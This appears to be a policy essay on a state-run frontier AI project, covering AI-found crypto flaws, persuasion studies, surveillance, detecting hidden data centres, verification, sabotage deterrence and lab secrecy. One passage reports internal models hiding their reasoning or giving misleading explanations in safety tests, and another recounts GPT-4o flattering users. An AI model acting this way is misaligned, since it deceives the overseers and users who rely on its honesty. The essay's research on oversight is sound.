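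Mythos also made a discovery in cryptography that an intelligence agency might have preferred to keep secret. HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it reduces the work needed to break a key by far more than half. Breaking a 128-bit key should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, but if its strength falls to 64 bits, it takes only about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

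The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, which almost any government could afford. A state's advantage would come from keeping the weakness secret. Anthropic published it before anyone had put HAWK into use, but a signals intelligence agency could have waited for other countries to adopt HAWK and then tried to forge their signatures.

A secret like this may not last, because others can find the same flaw with a similar model. Open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so an agency with the best private model might have about half a year before anyone could look for the same flaws with a free one. It may have less time than that, since Goldman and Grossman report that smaller, specialised models found some of the same flaws as Mythos. But a flaw is easier to find when researchers already know roughly where to look, and finding some flaws is much less useful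 to an attacker than finding nearly all of them. A state-run project with a real lead in general ability would therefore have a temporary but valuable advantage in hacking.

### Persuasion

Language models can be very persuasive when people talk to them openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

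Secret persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested it on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). A chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A government that quietly biased a popular assistant would therefore change public opinion little, at least over two months and on a subject that comes up only occasionally.

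Personal data may not help much either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier experiment with almost 77,000 people in Britain, found that training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. A state would therefore gain more from a persuasion-trained model than from its citizens' tax and health files. A company could train such a model too, although it would risk its reputation.

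Private information is more useful against a few chosen people. RedState's *Iran, China and a Yemeni Missile Cell All Tried to Weaponize Claude* (2026), a partisan outlet's summary of a report by Anthropic, describes a China-linked operation that searched more than 100 WhatsApp groups for Uyghurs in Syria who might become informants. Claude helped an operator who spoke no Arabic write to them and exploit their money troubles and worries about relatives in Xinjiang. The government behind such an operation could threaten or help those relatives, which a private persuader could not.

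### Domestic surveillance and the companies' limits

Companies have tried to stop governments from using their models for domestic surveillance. Pentagon officials told The New York Times that Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions. Months of negotiation reduced these to two, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which led to the legal dispute.

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" but wrote its own limits into the agreement. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026), the Pentagon may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also keeps the models in the cloud, monitors their use with its own software, and has engineers with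 security clearances working with the government.

After criticism, the two sides added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government buys. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the clause and adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a contract change to use OpenAI's services. Covering bought data matters because American agencies can often buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. But the clause bans only intentional surveillance, and a former Pentagon official told The Intercept that this wording was worryingly unclear. American law lets the NSA keep many messages it collects from Americans while monitoring foreigners, and an agency could argue that using a model to search them doesn't count as intentional surveillance.

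The Pentagon also asked for fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that called for special models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this and said it was not the final one. In either case, the document shows that the Pentagon wanted such a model, which a state-run project could train without a private lab's agreement.

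Removing the companies' limits would mainly make surveillance easier to sustain, because commercial models can already help people build it. RedState reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a nationwide system that could collect call records, text messages and phone calls. The system could reportedly recognise people by voice when they changed SIM cards, and compile a file on any phone number without a warrant. The consultant built it despite Anthropic's rules, but the company detected the activity and shut it down, which nobody outside the government could do if the model ran on the government's own chips.

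Computing power would not be a serious obstacle. At 170 million tokens per H100 per day, a model could read 100,000 tokens of records about each of 260 million adults in about 150,000 chip-days. The $9 billion that American intelligence agencies requested for chips would buy enough of them to finish in about 18 hours. Collecting and linking the records would take much longer, and in the United States it would break privacy laws unless Congress changed them. A weaker model would probably be good enough for much of this work, so a government that cared mainly about surveillance could download an open-weight model and avoid the cost of a frontier project.

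### Where the state's advantage lies

Connecting models to government systems should be one of a state's main advantages, but the American government has struggled with it so far. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems would take 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, couldn't run agents or work inside the official's email. The time comparison is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold loss of productivity would cancel out a large lead in model quality.

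Approval times vary a lot. The Pentagon told The New York Times that it had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was approved for unclassified military work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Companies can work closely with the armed forces when both sides want to. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements worth up to $200 million each under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI built military prototypes. In May 2026, the Pentagon made further deals to bring systems from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX onto classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*).

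*The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that a three-month lead in models can quickly disappear if the other side is better at using AI in its operations. Goldman and Grossman similarly think a good enough model, connected to the right data and weapons, is more useful than the newest one. The history of Maven supports this argument for targeting, but the argument is weaker for hacking, where a few months' lead can decide who finds a flaw first.

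For most intelligence and military work, a state's advantage comes from its data, the uses it permits and the systems it can connect to the model. It can have all of these with a private or open-weight model, and retrieval lets the model use secret files without being trained on them. Hacking and code-breaking are the best reasons to pay for a stronger general model. A state-run project would also protect the government from suppliers that refuse certain uses or withdraw their models, but a government that wants only this protection doesn't need to be ahead of the private labs.

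## Whether a large training project could be hidden

A state might want to hide that the project exists, where its buildings are, what methods its researchers use, and what its model can do. The buildings are the hardest to hide, because a data centre for frontier models can use as much electricity as a city and releases nearly all of it as heat. The project's existence is slightly easier to hide, since the same building could serve a government or an ordinary company. Methods and abilities leave very little physical evidence, and governments have kept comparable secrets for years or even decades.

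### What a gigawatt data centre gives away

OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and will use about as much electricity as Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It will cost $32 billion and take about two years to build. Around 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, and vetting that many builders from several companies would be difficult. Epoch AI concludes that a project of this size is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

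Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of an AI data centre. A rack of modern AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air alone can't remove that much heat, so engineers run liquid past the chips and carry the heat to large fans outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as features that help to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

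Observers can often learn details about a data centre from its paperwork. American data centres normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings. Observers would have fewer documents for a classified site, or for one in a country that doesn't publish permits, but they could still photograph the equipment.

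Chip purchases also leave records. Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has (*Geopolitics of AI*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments can also track shipments directly, as American officials secretly did with some AI chips to see whether they ended up in China (Fortune, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, 2025).

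### From counting fans to counting chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power mainly from its cooling equipment. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works:

- A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across.
- Epoch AI has compared the size and cooling capacity of hundreds of products. Its formula gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) for the seven towers, or about 30 MW each.
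- A permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies (144,480 / 3) × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.
- Lights and power supplies also produce heat, so the computers must use somewhat less than 210.5 MW. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power is at most 1.2 times what its computers use, which puts this building's computers between 175 and 210 MW.
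- Records of which chips Google owned when the building opened suggest what is inside. Dividing the power by the amount each chip needs gives the number of chips.

For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 237 MW of computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

Most estimates are less exact than the one for the cooling towers. According to product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the formula gives. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other figures, they were 77% to 118% of those figures. It expects its estimates of the power used for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Omaha, that range is about 170 to 330 MW, or roughly 140,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents if Epoch AI is right about the chips. The errors could be larger at unfamiliar sites, because Epoch AI adjusted the formula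 to fit some of the figures it used as a check.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled units for cooling towers and estimated a power use of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Several independent sources make such mistakes easier to catch. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power use, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

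A second study, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, used satellite images to check what companies said about their sites. A trained image analyst examined a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

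The analyst also looked at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Epoch AI's method gave an estimate of 200 to 500 MW, a wide range that includes the published figure of 300 MW. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, though xAI had been offered permits for only 15. Local people complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. The analyst had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an independent test of the method, but the mismatches at Ajman and Memphis are plain from the images.

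### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Google, xAI and the Ajman developer all wanted people to know about their data centres. Finding an unannounced one is harder, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images are poorly suited to it. Large buildings can look too generic to identify without other information.

Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, it covered 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on the United States. It has found some sites from very little information. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the area, noticed freshly cleared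 land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.

Satellite monitoring works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023 to August 2026, when it had 170 MW of computing equipment. Images showed when the buildings started operating, because turning fans left coloured streaks and water vapour condensed above the cooling towers. The first building went into operation 20 months after the land clearing began, so a rival watching by satellite would have had well over a year's warning. Huawei hadn't hidden the site, though, and construction began with an official ceremony.

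Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, estimated how large a site must be for outsiders to find it. They think observers could detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 MW, if nobody tried to hide them. In one test, a computer program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They could not rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They warn that the 10,000 figure is based on a single piece of public research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

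Even 10,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for one serious training run. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months, which is more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed. But a developer also has to run experiments. If the final run used about a tenth of the research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole programme would need around 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing in five months would take about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide.

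A state that wanted to beat the private labs through scale would need far more computing power. Five times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would be almost 9 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think that only about a million of the world's chips have untraceable owners, and these chips probably belong to many different companies. A government could therefore train a good model at a hidden site, but it couldn't secretly build up enough computing power to get well ahead of the private labs.

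### Who is using the building

Satellite images of a data centre rarely show whose model is running inside. Epoch AI often can't tell which lab rents a particular data centre, or how much of it, because the contracts are secret. A government that used commercial data centres could therefore make its project harder to detect than the buildings. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can see the broad shape of each other's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably learn in detail what those chips compute.

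A full consolidation would be obvious, however, because companies and their customers would lose access to chips they had been using. The project's budget could also leak. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) records that a secret $9 billion request for American intelligence agencies' chips became public in the same month that the White House approved it. The request was less than 4% of what a project the size of Apollo would spend in one year.

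China has recently kept a smaller technical project secret for longer. In a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. They finished it in early 2025, according to a Reuters report reproduced in OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that the engineers worked under false names. Reuters exposed the project in December 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor but is tiny compared with a gigawatt data centre. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about the project before reporters did.

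### What verification could detect

Researchers on arms control have asked how countries could check that nobody was breaking an agreement on AI. Their work is useful here because a secret state project would be the hardest case for them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to study projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They describe six methods:

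| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs the chips ran | Needs very secure chips, and some problems are unsolved |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Needs new hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Imprecise, and the analysis is unfinished |
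| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Hidden sites or false declarations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | The same | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | The same, without the other state's consent | Others can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that states using all six verification methods could eventually confirm that no large undeclared training was taking place. The three technical methods aren't ready, and until they improve, a determined state could probably evade them. They also require a country to let outsiders inspect its chips or attach devices to them, which a secret project would never allow. Intelligence work is the only one of the six methods that doesn't need the country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements because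 neither is reliable enough by itself.

People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. AI projects employ many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Builders and suppliers' staff would add many more. The number of researchers could fall as AI takes over their work, but people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

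The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about a case in which the United States and China cooperate. It estimated that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips if they opened their sales records and data centres to each other, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be about 30,000. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the project's team disagreed about secret programmes and still sees substantial uncertainty. The estimate is also of little use for judging what could be hidden without such an agreement.

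### How long governments have kept a technical lead secret

A training method can fit in a short document, so satellites and chip records are of little use for finding it. The best evidence about how long a method could stay secret comes from cryptography.

In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described the idea of public-key cryptography. A person publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps private a second key that decrypts it, so people who have never met can communicate securely. Ellis didn't have a practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially Cocks' method, which they named RSA, in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

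IBM and the NSA had a longer lead over academic researchers. By 1974, the IBM team designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew about differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes, which gives clues about the key. The NSA already knew the attack, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. IBM made DES resistant to the attack without explaining why. Academics could study the finished cipher for 15 years before the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed four years later that the company had known about it.

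Hiding what a model can do is closer to hiding that Britain had broken Germany's Enigma cipher. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, by the end of the war, yet the public learned of their success only in 1974. Britain protected the secret by limiting who saw the decrypted messages and how commanders used them. But it didn't keep the secret from its Soviet ally, because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley, passed decrypted messages to Moscow.

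The Manhattan Project followed a similar pattern. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making, and the American public first heard of it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet government had known for years, partly through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had also guessed, without help from spies, that something was happening. In early 1942, he noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

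| Secret | Insiders had it from | Public from | Time kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Method later known as RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| Breaking of Enigma | 1940 | 1974 | 34 years, but not from Soviet intelligence |
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1945 | 3 years, but not from Soviet intelligence |

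A secret kept for a long time isn't always valuable. GCHQ made little use of public-key cryptography at the time, so its lead gave Britain no great advantage. Soviet spies learned about the American nuclear weapons project, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, so the American lead lasted four years after the first test. Similarly, a rival that discovered an AI project early would still need the chips to build its own.

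### Why a language model project is different

The secrets at GCHQ and IBM lasted because few people knew them, the work needed no large facilities, and almost nobody outside was looking for the same thing. In the early 1970s, intelligence agencies employed many of the world's best cryptographers, and companies had little reason to compete with them.

A state-run project would need a large facility. It might restrict its most important methods to a few dozen researchers, as the NSA and IBM did, although dividing knowledge can slow the work. The biggest difference from the NSA and IBM case is that thousands of researchers at private labs are now trying to make the same improvements, and a successful one can be worth billions of dollars. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model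 with similar abilities, and published its method.

By selling o1, OpenAI showed competitors that the approach worked. A government that kept its model to itself wouldn't give them that hint, so its method might stay secret for longer. A lead of sixteen years still seems very unlikely. Several months to two years is a more reasonable guess for a method that private labs also have reason to look for. A technique they have no use for, such as one for handling a particular spy agency's data, might stay secret much longer.

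Flerov's clue would be weaker today, because the leading labs already publish little about their best methods. If well-known researchers suddenly left their companies and stopped appearing in public, that would be more revealing. Two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where researchers work.

The model's abilities are probably the easiest of the four things to hide, at least until someone uses them. Private labs already keep strong models to themselves for months, and a government could do so for longer because it has no customers waiting. But using an ability risks revealing it, a problem Britain faced after breaking Enigma. One unexplained break-in to a foreign network might have many causes, but a long series would make a rival suspicious. Baker and colleagues expect that the economic, scientific or military effects of a secret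 model could eventually expose it, perhaps only after it had done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

### Sabotage of a visible project

If rivals can see a project but can't tell how far it has got, they may assume the worst. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and then Scale AI head Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

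Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they think a huge guarded data centre could not stay secret and would invite the sabotage that would make it fail. They argue that a state with AI much smarter than people could overpower every other state, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten rivals, so rivals wouldn't wait to see which happened. Rivals could begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, then physically attack power plants or data centres, so no state should expect to win by racing ahead.

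The claim that sabotage would be feasible has some support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with specialists, warns that the supply chain for such a project is open to surveillance and sabotage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a warning about a "bad offense / defense mismatch" between Chinese attackers and American AI companies.

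In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions whether rivals would know when to act. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos and would have noticed a launch. A data centre looks the same from orbit whether its model is ordinary or close to a breakthrough, so a rival could attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. The objection is strong because methods and abilities are much easier to hide than buildings. Defenders of MAIM can answer that spies would supply what satellites miss, just as spies obtained secrets from Los Alamos, and that a state unsure whether its rivals will strike may still be cautious.

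Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack destroys cities, but sabotage may only delay an AI project, because the developer can keep copies of its weights and move its work to other data centres. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would also be an act of war against a nuclear power, so a government might prefer to risk falling behind. Cyberattacks are less dangerous to the attacker but less certain to stop a project.

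Companies have built data centres at the scale Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged one. Sabotage could have gone unnoticed, and rival governments may not yet believe that these companies are close to a decisive advantage. They might also see a private lab as less of a threat than a government that has announced a race for superintelligence. In that case, taking over the labs could increase the risk of an attack even if the government didn't add any chips.

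## How secrecy affects research, theft and oversight

Private labs already keep their strongest models from the public. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming, agent work and producing training data. It had no plans to sell the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Indian Express also reports on Models 3 and 4, which finished training between August and October. The public heard about all three within a few months, but a classified project could hide such models for years. It would also change who has a right to know about them.

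### What private labs hide and what they disclose

In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that their companies' internal models were far ahead of the public ones. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations in safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though an Anthropic spokesperson said this wouldn't make a model safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security.

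OpenAI has published results from a model it keeps secret. In September, it said an internal model had solved more than 100 open mathematics problems but didn't say which ones. In October, it posted 722 manuscripts with summaries of the model's reasoning, and said the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It did not name the model or release the prompts (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). About 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes 700 AI mathematics papers amid errors and questions").

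Mathematics is unusual because anyone can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. But outsiders can't tell how often the model failed on a given kind of problem, because OpenAI hasn't listed the unsolved ones. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

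METR has seen much more than the public, on terms that Anthropic largely set. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk were justified on balance. A year later, Anthropic had the right to veto another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing. But when METR submitted about 100 pages for its study of AI research at Anthropic, published in November, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

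Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said "We redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A government would give a similar reason for classifying them. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including a very uncertain estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's development (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, "Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI", 2026). It could also say that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

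Three weeks before that study came out, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives METR more freedom. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But Anthropic invited them and could presumably end the arrangement.

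Some disclosure doesn't depend on an invitation:

- Labs publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, when they release it. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.
- Companies that sell shares must tell investors about their finances and main risks. Anthropic's filing is the source of the best public figures on how a lab divides its computing.
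- The EU AI Act makes developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe document them and summarise their training data. For the largest models, developers must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties are weakest for models that never leave the lab. The critic Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains nothing binding on internal use. Practice also varies between countries. In one comparison of labs, Axios reported that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published no safety framework.

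### What classification would change

| | Private lab | Classified American project |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Public at release, sometimes earlier | Public only if officials choose |
| Safety reports | Public, with redactions | For people with clearance |
| Spending | In securities filings, for listed companies | In secret budget documents for cleared committees |
| Outside testing | By invitation, or by government institutes | By cleared testers |
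| Faults found by customers | Yes, after release | Only by cleared users |
| Staff who want to warn the public | Can resign and speak, within confidentiality agreements | May commit a crime if they reveal secrets |

Most of the public duties that private labs have would not apply to a federal project. State laws generally can't bind it, it has no shareholders, and the EU AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. But it would answer to Congress and an inspector general, who have powers that METR lacks. Congressional committees can withhold money and demand testimony. An inspector general, the internal investigator of a federal agency, can demand records and take complaints from staff.

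If a project's existence were classified, its staff couldn't warn the public as employees of private labs have, and losing those warnings would matter a lot. In September 2026, the Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon wrote on social media that his company and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives (Fortune (2026)). After Coxon resigned, President Trump made a series of changes to AI policy, according to the Associated Press. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and then discussed the company's safety culture on a popular podcast (Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Both gave the public useful information without needing to reveal technical secrets.

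### Research behind a fence

Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, is the best-known example of secret research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed in compartmentalisation, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to let the scientific staff discuss the whole bomb. The scientists held a weekly colloquium about the laboratory's problems, while censors read their letters and the army restricted their travel.

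This openness helped when the original plan failed. In 1944, Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from the new reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the planned gun design, which would have fired one piece of plutonium into another. In August, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Physicists, chemists, mathematicians and explosives experts had to solve this together, and they tested a bomb 11 months later. We can't test how the project would have gone under stricter rules, but people who knew only their own tasks seem unlikely to have changed direction so quickly.

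In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. They also found a way to work on several problems at once, so learning the purpose of the work doesn't account for the whole increase, and Feynman may have embellished the story.

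Richard Feynman also described how secrecy endangered workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. They didn't know what the material was for, so they didn't know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist that the army explain the danger to them. Secrecy inside an AI project could create similar dangers, for example if a team connected a model to an important system without knowing how the model had behaved in another team's tests.

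A merged AI project would lose much of its purpose without internal discussion. Suppose that five teams each find a different method that cuts the compute needed for training by a fifth. A team that learns all five methods needs only 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the original compute, while a team that knows only its own still needs four fifths. Real methods rarely combine this well, and private labs already learn some of each other's secrets when staff change jobs. Even so, merging labs and then separating their researchers would cost a lot of money for little benefit.

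Oppenheimer let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work openly with each other, so a spy among them, such as Klaus Fuchs, could learn about the whole design. A modern project could let its staff discuss general methods openly and restrict access only to the exact settings, the data and the weights, which would protect the weights better than the ideas.

Researchers would also have to accept rules that the labs have avoided. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes checks on family and travel, constant monitoring, and inspections of private phones and laptops. It also recommends new sites far from cities, where eavesdroppers with laser microphones would find it harder to hide. The Harrises acknowledge that these measures slow research, and they want the government to pay for software that makes secure work less inconvenient.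 They expect many of the best researchers to come anyway because they see the work as a calling.

A ban on publishing would be less of a drawback than it once was, since private labs already publish so little. It could still make recruitment harder, because a researcher who spent five years on secret work would have little to show the next employer.

Customers, who find faults that a lab's own tests miss, are harder to replace. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. It had done well in standard tests, but users complained at once, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. A few thousand cleared officials would make less varied requests, and they would find fewer such faults and find them later. The project could give the public a weaker version or pay people to attack the model, though paid testers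 tend to look for problems that someone has already thought of.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, defined five security levels by the attackers that each can probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
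| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | 10 experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A state-run project ahead of every rival would need SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states, because its weights would be worth far more than $1 billion. Anthropic spends $1 billion on computing in about nine days. RAND's researchers thought that SL5 was not yet feasible and that labs would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

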